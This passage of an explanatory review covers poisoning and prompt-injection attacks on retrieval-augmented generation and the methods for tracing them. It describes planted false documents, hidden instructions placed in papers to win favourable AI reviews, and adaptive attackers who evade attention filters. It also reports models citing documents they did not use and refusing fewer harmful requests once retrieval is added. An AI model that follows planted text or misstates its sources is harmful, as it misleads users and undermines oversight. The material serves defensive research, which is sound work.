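The precision figures measure how many of the named documents were planted, not whether each one affected the answer. A follow-up test with three planted documents per question gives better evidence of cause. Removing the five documents that AttnTrace named cut the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions from 49% to 4%, compared with 6% when there was no attack. This shows that the named documents included the cause, but not that each one affected the answer.

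The same test worked for models whose attention weights are not public. With GPT-5 as the generator and attention weights taken from Llama-3.1-8B, removal cut the attack success rate from 42% to 4%. Llama's weights usually identified the text that had misled GPT-5 in this test, but they can't show what happened inside GPT-5.

*AttnTrace* also describes a case outside the benchmarks. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to obtain favourable AI-written reviews. GPT-4o-mini reviewed one such paper and strongly recommended it. AttnTrace used Llama's attention to search the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

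### Attackers who avoid attention

Attention can also serve as a filter before anyone knows that an answer is wrong. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, score each retrieved document by its share of the answer's attention, counting either all of its tokens or only its five or ten most attended ones. With ten documents, the average share is always 10%. If one document has 28% and the other nine have 8% each, the variance is

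[(28 − 10)² + 9 × (8 − 10)²] / 10 = 36

The variance is above the filter's threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the document with 28%. It then recalculates the shares and repeats the process until the variance is low enough or it has removed the maximum number of documents. In the main tests this maximum was one document in ten, the same number the attacker planted, which a real defender wouldn't know.

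Choudhary and colleagues tested the signal itself by comparing a clean set of documents with a poisoned one and guessing that the set with the higher variance was poisoned. They were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The test included only successful attacks and always supplied a clean set for comparison, so 78% isn't the detection rate of a working system.

The filter's effect varied between generators. These are the ASRs on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, for the version that counts five tokens:

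| Generator and attack | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, planted instruction | 88% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 7B version), planted instruction | 50% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 7B version), false statements | 17% | 20% |

Counting all tokens worked better for the DeepSeek model, with attack success rates of 10% and 9%, but worse for Llama 2. When there was no attack, the filter reduced accuracy by an average of 4% to 6% across the experiments.

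High attention does not mean that a document is false. The filter assumes that at least two clean documents support the right answer, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove a document that is one of very few with the right answer. If only one page in a company's records contains the refund policy, the filter could remove that page.

They also say they don't treat attention as a causal measure, and their own tests with adaptive attackers support this caution. The attackers had full access to the model and the prompt, and designed documents to produce the target answer while keeping the attention shares even. Their ASR reached 35%, so a document can sometimes determine the answer without standing out enough for the filter to stop it. Each question took up to 10,000 seconds of computation, or nearly three hours. The tests used only 20 questions per dataset, so the 95% confidence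 interval for the 35% figure is about 18% to 57%.

*AttnTrace* reports a better result against an attacker who tries to keep attention on the planted document low. Its method found the document in every successful attack. But AttnTrace only has to rank documents after someone has reported a wrong answer, while a filter has to decide whether to remove any. The planted document was also always last in the prompt, and Choudhary and colleagues found that later documents get slightly more attention, so placing it elsewhere would be a harder test.

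### What a probe can predict

Activations are the values a model computes at each layer. Researchers often study the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its results. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these values. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector x by learned weights w:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, used such a probe to detect conflicts between a document and the model's memory. They first asked Llama-3-8B each question without documents to get its answer from memory. They then gave it a document that supported or contradicted that answer, and recorded the activations just before the model generated its first token.

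In the early layers, the probe did no better than guessing. The signal appeared around the eighth of the model's 32 layers and was strongest at the fourteenth, where the probe was right about 90% of the time. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the document or its memory, worked best at the sixteenth layer. This suggests that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

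The probe may be detecting something other than conflict. If the conflicting documents were edited and read slightly oddly, it could have learned to recognise the oddness. Its poor results in the early layers make a simple difference in vocabulary unlikely, but they don't rule out a subtler difference. The test also used only one piece of evidence per question, so even a perfect probe could only show whether the model had followed that evidence or its memory, not which of five documents it had followed.

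A probe can predict an outcome from activations that don't cause it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. To find out whether an activation affects the answer, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the activations

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) made this kind of change in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given input. They compared cases where the model had followed the document with cases where it had followed its memory, and kept the features that best distinguished the two.

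To push the model towards relying on its memory, the method lowers the features associated with following the document and raises those associated with memory. Suppose a document feature is at 3 and its usual level when the model follows documents is 5. The method subtracts 3 rather than 5, because it never removes more than is there. If a memory feature is at 1 and its usual level when the model relies on memory is 4, the method adds 3 to bring it up to that level. It then converts these changes into an edit of the original activation, and a setting controls the edit's strength.

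Zhao and colleagues report that the same method can also control the model's choice of source. It did so better than earlier ways of editing activations, by 10%, and better than putting worked examples in the prompt, by 7%. It used fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers of Gemma-2-9B.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe, because changing the activations changed the answers. But it still doesn't explain an individual answer, because a feature that can force the model to use its memory may not be what made it do so in an ordinary case. The features also distinguish only between documents and memory, not between one document and another.

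*ReDeEP* (2024) measures the two sources separately. Its context score describes how much certain attention heads draw on the retrieved documents. Its stored-knowledge score describes how much certain feed-forward layers, the parts of the model that process each token's vector separately, contribute from what the model learned in training. The method combines them for each token:

hallucination score = α × (stored-knowledge scores) − β × (context scores)

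Here α and β are positive numbers estimated by regression, and an answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. A high score means the model relied heavily on its training and little on the documents.

ReDeEP's calculation only predicts hallucinations. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on this work, explains that ReDeEP also has a separate step to reduce them by strengthening the attention heads and weakening the feed-forward layers.

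In the bridge example, this step would make the planted document more influential if the generator had learned the correct year in training, because it would weaken the layers that supply that year. ReDeEP detects answers that depart from the documents, but a successful poisoning attack produces an answer that follows them. A generator that copied 1923 from D would have a high context score and a low stored-knowledge score, so ReDeEP would probably rate the false answer as sound.

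Two other methods from 2024 use a model's internal values without editing them. One of them, RevPRAG, trains a classifier to distinguish poisoned answers from ordinary ones by the activations that accompany them. The classifier can flag a suspect answer, but this kind of probe doesn't identify the document responsible.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues introduced MIRAGE, a method for linking answers to documents, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions with and without the documents to find which words in the answer depend on them. It then traces those words to particular documents using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each input token would affect the prediction.

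MIRAGE's comparison with and without documents is an ablation, so it gives some causal evidence that the documents as a group mattered. The step that picks out one document gives weaker evidence, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, not of removing a whole document. The plain gradient method did very badly in the *AttnTrace* comparison, but it lacks MIRAGE's first step, so the result doesn't show how well MIRAGE would do.

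### Citations that support and citations that explain

Many RAG systems ask the generator to cite the documents behind each statement. The citation is generated text, so it isn't a record of how the model reached the answer. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting document, so their citations can't show which document the model used.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a retrieved document that had a causal effect on the statement. The bridge example gives four possibilities:

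| | The document caused the answer | The document didn't cause the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The generator reads 1923 in D and cites D | The generator learned 1923 in training and cites D |
| It doesn't support the answer | The generator misreads A as giving 1923 and cites A | The generator learned 1923 in training and cites A |

Most citation tests use a language model to check whether the cited document supports the statement. They don't show whether the answering model used that document. When the document supports the statement, the user sees the same answer and citation whether or not the model used it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised when the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to match.

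Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase, usually two to four tokens long, for which the model had given a citation, and added it to a different document without explanation. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

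| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages include only cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

These results are good evidence that Command R+ often attached citations by matching words. The paper also says that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but the test doesn't establish this. The figure is the share of specially altered documents that the model cited, and ordinary citations may be more reliable. The added phrase could also have influenced the new answer, in which case the citation would have been partly faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added phrase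 leaves the model's reasoning unchanged, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

The figure for random documents may be much lower because Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, so it probably excluded most of the random ones before it chose its citations. The other two rows are more relevant to poisoning, because an attacker's document is usually on topic.

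*AttnTrace* more recently tested the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which texts supported its answer, the model cited 62% to 74% of the PoisonedRAG documents, but only 16% to 22% of the passages containing planted instructions. An instruction can cause an answer without supporting it, so a model asked for supporting texts may not cite it. The contexts in the instruction test were also much longer, which could explain some of the difference. An attacker can also plant instructions that make the model cite the wrong documents.

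There is also no fully reliable way to check a citation afterwards, because the tests in *Cited but Unused* did not perfectly separate answers taken from documents from those taken from memory.

A faithful citation would help an investigator find a document planted in a poisoning attack, but it wouldn't warn the user. If the generator reads 1923 in D, answers 1923 and cites D, the document supports the answer and the citation correctly identifies the source. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that a wrong answer may have a correct citation. Support depends only on what the answer and the document say, and an attacker who writes a document to produce a particular answer will normally make sure that the document states it.

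Even the causal check is harder when there are several planted documents. If D and E both contain the answer 1923 and the generator cites only D, correcting D would leave the answer unchanged because E still contains it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their condition for a faithful citation, which is that if the relevant information in the cited document changes, either the statement changes or the model reaches it another way, such as from another document. But when the answer stays the same, its text alone can't show whether the model switched from D to E or never used D.

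## Was the retriever or the generator at fault?

An investigator who has shown that documents D and E caused the wrong date in the bridge example still doesn't know which component to repair. The retriever could have prevented the error by leaving out the two false documents, and the generator could have prevented it by following the three correct ones.

### Changing the documents and asking again

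One way to find out is diagnosis by substitution, which changes the documents while keeping the question and generator fixed. The investigator asks the question with no documents, with the retrieved documents, with the retrieved documents minus the suspect ones, and with gold documents only. The table covers cases where the generator answers wrongly from the retrieved documents.

| No documents | Suspects removed | Gold documents | Likely explanation |
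|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The suspects caused the error, and the other documents support the right answer |
| Right | Right | Right | The suspects overrode an answer the generator knew, and the other documents may have added nothing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The retriever missed the evidence, more false documents remain, or the generator overlooked the evidence among other text |
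| Right | Wrong | Right | The remaining documents also mislead or distract the generator |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The generator can't use good evidence, the gold documents are inadequate, or the scorer is rejecting a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Any documents, or the instructions that come with them, spoil the answer |

In the bridge example, removing D and E together restores the right answer, but removing only D does not. An investigator who suspected only D might therefore wrongly conclude that the retriever had missed the evidence.

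The gold-only test both adds good evidence and removes everything else. A fifth test, which adds a gold document to the retrieved ones, helps separate these effects. If the answer becomes right, the evidence was probably missing before. If it stays wrong, something in the other documents is stopping the generator from using the evidence. Generators can also give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating each test and comparing the shares of right answers is safer.

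### Measuring an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, which a simple right-or-wrong score doesn't capture. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, therefore split the answer and a reference answer into separate claims. A language model then checks which claims the other texts support. Five of their measures are useful for diagnosis:

claim recall = reference claims found in the retrieved text / all reference claims

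context utilisation = reference claims found in both the retrieved text and the answer / reference claims found in the retrieved text

noise sensitivity = wrong claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports / all claims in the answer

hallucination = wrong claims in the answer that the retrieved text doesn't support / all claims in the answer

self-knowledge = correct claims in the answer that the retrieved text doesn't support / all claims in the answer

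Claim recall measures the retriever, and the other four metrics measure the generator. Suppose a reference answer contains five claims and the retrieved text contains four of them, so claim recall is 0.8. The system's answer makes six claims. Three are among the four the retriever found, so context utilisation is 0.75. One is the fifth reference claim, which the generator must have known already, so self-knowledge is 1/6. Of the two wrong claims, one repeats an error in a retrieved document and the other appears in no retrieved document, so noise sensitivity and hallucination are each 1/6.

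Ru and colleagues tested two retrievers with four generators on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The table shows the results for two of the generators. The noise column counts only errors found in chunks that also contain a reference claim.

| Retriever and generator | Claim recall | Context utilisation | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-4 | 74.0% | 61.4% | 26.2% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
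| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 83.5% | 60.4% | 28.9% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| BM25, Llama3-70B | 74.0% | 56.2% | 30.4% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| E5-Mistral, Llama3-70B | 83.5% | 57.6% | 31.7% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Multiplying claim recall by context utilisation gives a rough estimate of the share of reference claims that the retriever found and the generator then used. For GPT-4 with E5-Mistral, this is about 50%. Another 33% were in the prompt but not in the answer, and the retriever missed the remaining 17%. So the generator omitted about twice as many claims as the retriever missed. These models date from 2024, and the split may be quite different for current ones.

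The noise figures are harder to interpret. Across all eight systems, errors from chunks that contained a reference claim made up 26% to 37% of the answers' claims, compared with 4% to 6% for errors from other chunks. Ru and colleagues take this to mean that generators rely on a relevant chunk as a whole. But they acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish claims that contradict the reference answer from claims it doesn't mention. A true detail copied from a relevant chunk can therefore count as noise, and relevant chunks presumably contain more such details than other chunks do.

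The measures also tend to make the generator look at fault when documents are false. In the bridge example, the only reference claim is that the bridge opened in 1932. Documents A, B and C contain it, so claim recall is 100%, even though the retriever also fetched two false documents. The generator's context utilisation is 0% and its noise sensitivity is 100%. Ru and colleagues also score the retriever by the share of chunks that contain a reference claim. That score would be 60% here, but it would also be 60% if the two false documents were replaced with harmless pages about another bridge.

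To validate the scores, annotators compared 280 pairs of answers, with two people judging each pair. RAGChecker's overall score correlated at 0.62 with their preferences, compared with 0.70 between annotators and 0.48 for the best competing measure. The annotators also saw critiques written by GPT-4, which may have moved their judgements closer to a language model's. They rated correctness, completeness and overall quality, so the comparison supports RAGChecker's overall scores but doesn't test whether the hallucination or noise scores correctly identify the cause of an error.

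### Did the documents contain enough to answer?

RAGChecker needs a reference answer, which the owner of a working system usually doesn't have. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that works without one. A context is sufficient if it contains the information for a definite, plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

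A context can be sufficient and still be false. Document D, for example, is sufficient on its own because it clearly states that the bridge opened in 1923. The five documents together are insufficient because they contradict each other, but the context would become sufficient if an attacker pushed A, B and C out of the prompt. The sufficiency test can help to separate missing evidence from misread evidence, but it can't detect a successful poisoning attack.

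Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 cases that people had already labelled. Its labels matched the human labels in 93% of cases (95% interval about 87% to 96%). A check for whether the text contained the right answer, which must be known in advance, matched the human labels in 81% of cases.

Musique was one of several question sets tested with the method, and its questions require combining two to four facts. The method classified 55% of its contexts as insufficient, so a benchmark score there doesn't measure how well the generator reads good evidence. The strongest models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were probably lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In other cases, the text supplied one fact that the model was missing. An insufficient context therefore doesn't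 prove that better retrieval was necessary.

Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. Sometimes the document disagreed with the reference answer, and sometimes the model failed to combine the facts. In many cases, Joren and colleagues had difficulty telling where the error came from.

Retrieval also made the models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without documents and 19% with them. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered some of the questions, but the models often gave a wrong answer when the context was insufficient.

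### Errors by the judge model

These diagnoses all depend on a scorer, usually a judge model. If the scorer makes independent errors on 5% of answers, about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of four-test result patterns will contain at least one error. In practice the errors are probably correlated. A judge that rejects an unusual but correct wording may reject it in all four tests, and the generator will then seem unable to use gold documents.

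The same problem affects claim-level scores. Ru and colleagues report that their claim checker was 72% accurate on a separate benchmark when the context was noisy. Suppose a generator takes every claim from the retrieved text, but the checker fails to find 5% of them there. Hallucination and self-knowledge will then add up to 5%, although both should be zero. Checking errors could produce hallucination rates in the published range of 3% to 10%, so small differences between systems mean little until a person has checked a sample of the claims.

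### When fault has no unique division

Even with perfect scoring, there may be no correct way to split the blame. In the bridge example, a retriever that drops D and E would fix the answer on its own, and so would a generator that follows the three correct documents.

Now suppose that the retriever finds no correct document, and that the generator can't answer correctly without one but would ignore it if it received one. The system then produces the right answer only if both components are repaired, because a repaired retriever would supply a document that the generator ignores, and a repaired generator would still have no correct document to use.

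Shapley values can divide the credit for a repair between the two components, just as they divide the responsibility for an answer among documents. Let v be 1 if the answer is right after a given set of repairs and 0 if it is wrong. With two components, there are only two orders in which to make the repairs:

retriever's share = ½ [v(retriever) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(generator)]

For the bridge example, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. When both repairs are necessary, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5.

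| | Either repair is enough | Both repairs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | Wrong | Wrong |
| Retriever repaired | Right | Wrong |
| Generator repaired | Right | Wrong |
| Both repaired | Right | Right |
| Retriever's share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generator's share | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with documents, the owner can't tell from equal shares whether to make one repair or two. Averaging over many questions loses even more information. Suppose an evaluator attributes 50% of 100 failures to the retriever. Repairing only the retriever would fix all 100 if either repair is enough for every question, none if every question needs both repairs, and 50 if half the failures come only from the retriever and half only from the generator. The results of the repair tests distinguish these three cases, so an evaluator should report those results alongside any shares.

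An evaluator can run the tests by using gold documents in place of a repaired retriever and a different model in place of a repaired generator. The result depends on which replacements the evaluator chooses. A generator that follows the majority would repair the bridge example, but it would fail with four false documents and three correct ones. *RECTIFY* (2026) presents an interactive workbench for the broader job of diagnosing a RAG system, repairing it and verifying the repair.

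How well a repair to the retriever works can depend on the generator. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that can refuse to return results and explain why. With Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, an explained refusal more than tripled the rate at which the models declined unanswerable questions and cut false answers by 84%, without lowering accuracy on answerable ones. It helped little with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For those two models, the paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the question. Someone who tested the tool only with Opus 5.5 might have concluded that the retriever had nothing to do with the false answers.

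Fixing one fault can also worsen another. When Ru and colleagues instructed generators to make better use of the documents, rely on them faithfully and watch for errors, context utilisation rose from 59% to 64%, but noise sensitivity rose from 35% to 38%.

### Why generators follow one text over another

When the prompt contains both correct and false documents, the form of the text can affect which one the generator follows. In *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied "chains of evidence", which are passages that are relevant to the question and support one another. They used 1,336 questions that require combining facts, and compared intact chains with versions that lacked key sentences or used vaguer terms in place of specific names.

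Across five models, accuracy averaged 92% with intact chains, about 70% with missing sentences and 76% with vaguer terms. Adding irrelevant text until it made up three quarters of the context lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for intact chains, but by 9 to 13 points for broken ones.

This doesn't show a preference by itself, because a broken chain may also lack information the model needs to work out the answer. Chang and colleagues also tested chains that led to a false answer. On HotpotQA, with no irrelevant text, GPT-4 gave the false answer 87% of the time with an intact false chain and 52% to 59% of the time with a broken one. The gap was much smaller for Llama2-13B (78% against 73% to 77%). So false evidence was more misleading when it was complete, but the broken chains may also have contained less support for the false answer. A fairer test of preference would put two equally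 complete chains in the same prompt, one true and one false.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) comes closer to this. The researchers first asked a model each question twice, once with a passage retrieved from Wikipedia and once with a passage of similar length written by a language model. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with exactly one of the passages. They then gave the model both passages and traced its answer to one of them by checking which of the two earlier answers it matched. The table gives each model's accuracy on Natural Questions when it received both passages and had written the generated one itself.

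| Model | Only the generated passage is right | Only the retrieved passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 15% |
| Llama2-13B | 90% | 19% |
| Llama2-7B | 71% | 22% |

Every model had answered all of the questions in the second column correctly from the retrieved passage alone, but adding a false generated passage usually made the answer wrong.

Agreement with what the model already believed wasn't the main reason GPT-3.5 favored its own generated passages over retrieved ones. When the researchers looked only at questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from both passages, it still followed the generated passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% of the time.

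Two other explanations better account for the models' preference for generated passages. The generated passages were more similar to the question than the retrieved ones, and the preference was stronger when this difference was larger. The retrieved passages were also incomplete, because the retrieval system had cut articles into pieces of about 100 words. Cutting off the generated passages in a similar way weakened the preference. Among answers that matched one of the two passages, the share from the generated passage fell from 80% to 61% for Llama2-13B and from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5.

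These models are old, so the size of the preference may have changed. But cutting up text is a choice made when preparing the corpus, and it changed which passage the generator followed, which makes it harder to divide fault between the retriever and the generator. The preference may also have made the generator more likely to follow the extra correct documents in Zhang and colleagues' test, because a language model wrote them.

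### Fewer refusals after retrieval

Sometimes no particular document explains the failure. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still refused harmful or prejudiced requests when they could search for information. The table gives the refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of harmful requests. The last column shows the rates when the models were also told to consider safety before searching and answering.

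| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia search | Web search | Wikipedia search with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 75% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 70% |

The margins of error are 6 to 12 points, so GPT-4o-mini's drop with Wikipedia could be due to chance. The drops for the other four models are much larger. Safety instructions recovered part of the loss but did not return any model to its original rate.

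In another test with Llama3.2-3B, retrieving one document noticeably lowered the refusal rate, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of search lowered it only slightly more. Removing nine out of ten documents would therefore leave most of the problem. This matches the last row of the substitution table, where the model behaves correctly only when given no documents.

Refusals also stayed below the rate without retrieval when Yu and colleagues improved the search, raising the share of relevant documents it found in the top five results from 17% to 50%. They measured this improvement on HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, so the 50% doesn't show how accurate the documents were for harmful requests. Still, the result counts against the idea that poor search results alone caused the drop in refusals.

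The prompts may be responsible rather than the documents. The models with retrieval also had prompts that told them to search and summarise, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions could push a model towards completing the task. Their main comparison changes both the prompt and the documents. Running the same search prompt with no documents returned would help to separate the two explanations.

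A lower refusal rate also doesn't measure harm directly. On XSTest, another set of requests, Llama3.2-3B's refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% with Wikipedia search, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which compares scientific agents with the models they are built on, likewise warns that refusal rates and attack success rates measure different outcomes. A response that isn't a refusal could be harmful, harmless or useless, so someone has to read it to judge whether it is harmful.

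## How reliably can planted documents be traced after a wrong answer?

Suppose a user reports that the system wrongly gave 1923 as the year a bridge opened. The system's owner wants to use the question and the wrong answer to find which documents to remove from a corpus of perhaps millions. Methods such as TracLLM and AttnTrace return as many documents as the investigator asks for, but a tracing tool has to determine how many to flag. It usually has to do this without access to the internals of the retriever or the generator, because many owners rent both from other companies.

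### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which they describe as the first tracing system for RAG. Several of them also built RAG Security Bench. The tool works in rounds:

1. Retrieve the top k documents for the reported question.
2. Show a judge model the question, the reported answer and one document at a time, and ask whether the document tries to induce that answer, true or not.
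3. Set aside every document that gets a "yes", and search again without them.
4. Stop once the judge has cleared k documents.

The tool uses only the judge's yes or no, with no numerical score or threshold, and it identifies whole documents. In the bridge example, it would set aside D and E, then check the two documents that replace them in case they contain the same false claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with two versions of PoisonedRAG and an instruction injection attack. They planted five documents per question and collected 50 successful attacks for each combination. The tool correctly classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the documents it examined (detection accuracy). It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the documents that were not planted (false positive rate) and missed at most 3.2% of those that were (false negative rate).

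RAGForensics beat all six baselines only against PoisonedRAG, although the paper introducing it claims this more generally. Against instruction injection, asking the generator which documents it had used was slightly more accurate than RAGForensics on two of the three question sets (100% against 99.6%, and 99.1% against 98.2%). But asking the generator missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's documents, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

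### RAGOrigin

RAGForensics depends on a judge model that reads the planted text, and that text can mislead the judge. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much of the same team, reports that RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the documents planted to cause refusals on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The paper's replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on scores instead of a judge's verdict.

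To narrow the search, the tool first ranks the corpus by similarity to the question, cuts the ranking into groups of k, and has the generator answer from each group separately. A judge model checks whether each answer matches the reported wrong answer. The search stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce it. With k = 5, if all five planted documents are in the top five, the first group reproduces the wrong answer, the second doesn't, and the tool stops with ten candidates. If planted documents fill the first two groups, it stops with twenty.

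Each candidate then gets three scores:

- Retrieval similarity is the same similarity to the question that determines the document's rank.
- Semantic relevance is the average log probability that a second language model gives to the words of the question after reading the document.
- Influence on the answer is the average log probability that this model gives to the words of the wrong answer after reading the document and the question.

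These scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each to a z-score and averages the three:

z = (score − average over the candidates) / standard deviation over the candidates

responsibility = (z for similarity + z for relevance + z for influence) / 3

Suppose document D has z-scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0, which average to a responsibility of 1.5. Document A, which gives the correct year, has z-scores of 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5, which average to 0.5. Most of the difference comes from the last score, because the first two measure relevance to the question, and an accurate document like A is about as relevant as D.

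The tool sets the threshold with k-means clustering, which here splits the responsibility scores into two groups so that each score is close to its group's average. It then flags every document in the higher-scoring group as planted. This requires no fixed cut-off, but it always produces two groups, even when the candidates are all planted or all clean. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that skipped the narrowing and clustered only the top five documents. On Natural Questions, it missed 35% to 80% of the planted documents in six of nine attacks. In those tests nearly all of the five were planted, so the split put some planted documents in the lower group. By the same logic, if none of the candidates is planted, the tool will still flag some of them.

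The main tests used five question sets and nine attacks, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. The false positive rate never exceeded 3%, and the false negative rate stayed below 1%. Further tests, which included a combined corpus of 16.7 million texts and a set of questions with long answers, brought the totals to seven datasets and fifteen attacks and produced similar results. The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate for some of the tests on Natural Questions.

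| Method | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Instruction injection | Refusal | Refusal on a trigger (Phantom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| RAGForensics | 5% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0% / 61% | 2% / 79% |
| RobustRAG, adapted | 40% / 6% | 9% / 20% | 4% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| ContextCite | 28% / 33% | 26% / 32% | 24% / 24% | 32% / 32% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

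Zhang and colleagues attribute ContextCite's poor results to its reliance on a single measure. Its scores also fall when several documents make the same claim, as they do here, and its designers built it to rank sources rather than to separate those that caused a wrong answer from those that did not.

Like AttnTrace's precision figures, these rates count planted documents without showing whether they caused the wrong answer, so the researchers also removed the documents each method had named and measured the attack success rate again. With RAGOrigin, the rate fell to between 0% and 1% in every test. With RAGForensics, it remained between 55% and 97% for the four refusal attacks.

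Tracing one answer took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds, but on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs working in parallel. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the matches, cost at most $0.0004 in fees per report, not counting the hardware. RAGForensics had similar times and fees.

### How many honest documents get accused?

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most of the documents a detector flags can be honest, because a corpus contains far more honest documents than planted ones. In a corpus of 10,000 honest documents and 5 planted ones, the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the honest documents, or 100. Even if it also caught all 5 planted documents, only 5 of the 105 flagged documents, or about 5%, would be planted. Over the 2.7 million texts used with Natural Questions, the same rate would produce about 27,000 false positives.

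Narrowing the search greatly reduces the number of false positives. If 30 candidates remain, including all 5 planted documents, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of the 25 unplanted ones would flag, on average, one of them for every four reports. About 95% of the documents it flags would be planted.

This calculation assumes that the rate stays at 1%, but it could rise. The remaining honest documents are the ones most similar to the question, so they are probably harder to tell from planted ones than a random page is. Narrowing can also leave out a planted document, which then won't be scored later.

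The perplexity filter's results allow an estimate of how many candidates RAGOrigin examined. In the black-box PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, the filter flagged almost no documents, so its 57% accuracy must mean that about 57% of the candidates were not planted and 43% were. With five planted documents per question, that is about 12 candidates per question. The same calculation gives about 22 on HotpotQA.

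Over 100 reports on Natural Questions, RAGOrigin would then have examined about 660 clean documents and wrongly flagged about seven of them, while correctly flagging 500 planted ones. This is an excellent result for an owner who knows that every report concerns an attack. But the published detection accuracy describes an unusually balanced problem, in which nearly half of the documents examined are planted.

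### Naming characters instead of documents

A planted claim may be one sentence in a long page that is otherwise accurate, so deleting the whole page also removes good information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore presents RAGCharacter, a method that tries to find the exact characters responsible.

The system logs each prompt and where each document appeared in it. After a wrong answer, it examines only the documents in that prompt. It first finds the highest-ranked document that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and runs the generator again. If the wrong answer disappears, the search ends after one extra run. Otherwise, the system masks up to five documents one at a time and selects the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most. Within that document, it tests up to five sentences, then up to twelve shorter passages, and finally repeatedly halves the passage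 with the strongest effect. If the error persists, it can repeat the process, up to three rounds in total.

This tool doesn't need a numerical threshold either, because the test for success is whether the wrong answer goes away. It uses the log, so later changes to the corpus don't affect it. But it can't find a planted document that ranked just below the cut-off and would enter the prompt next. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both look for such documents.

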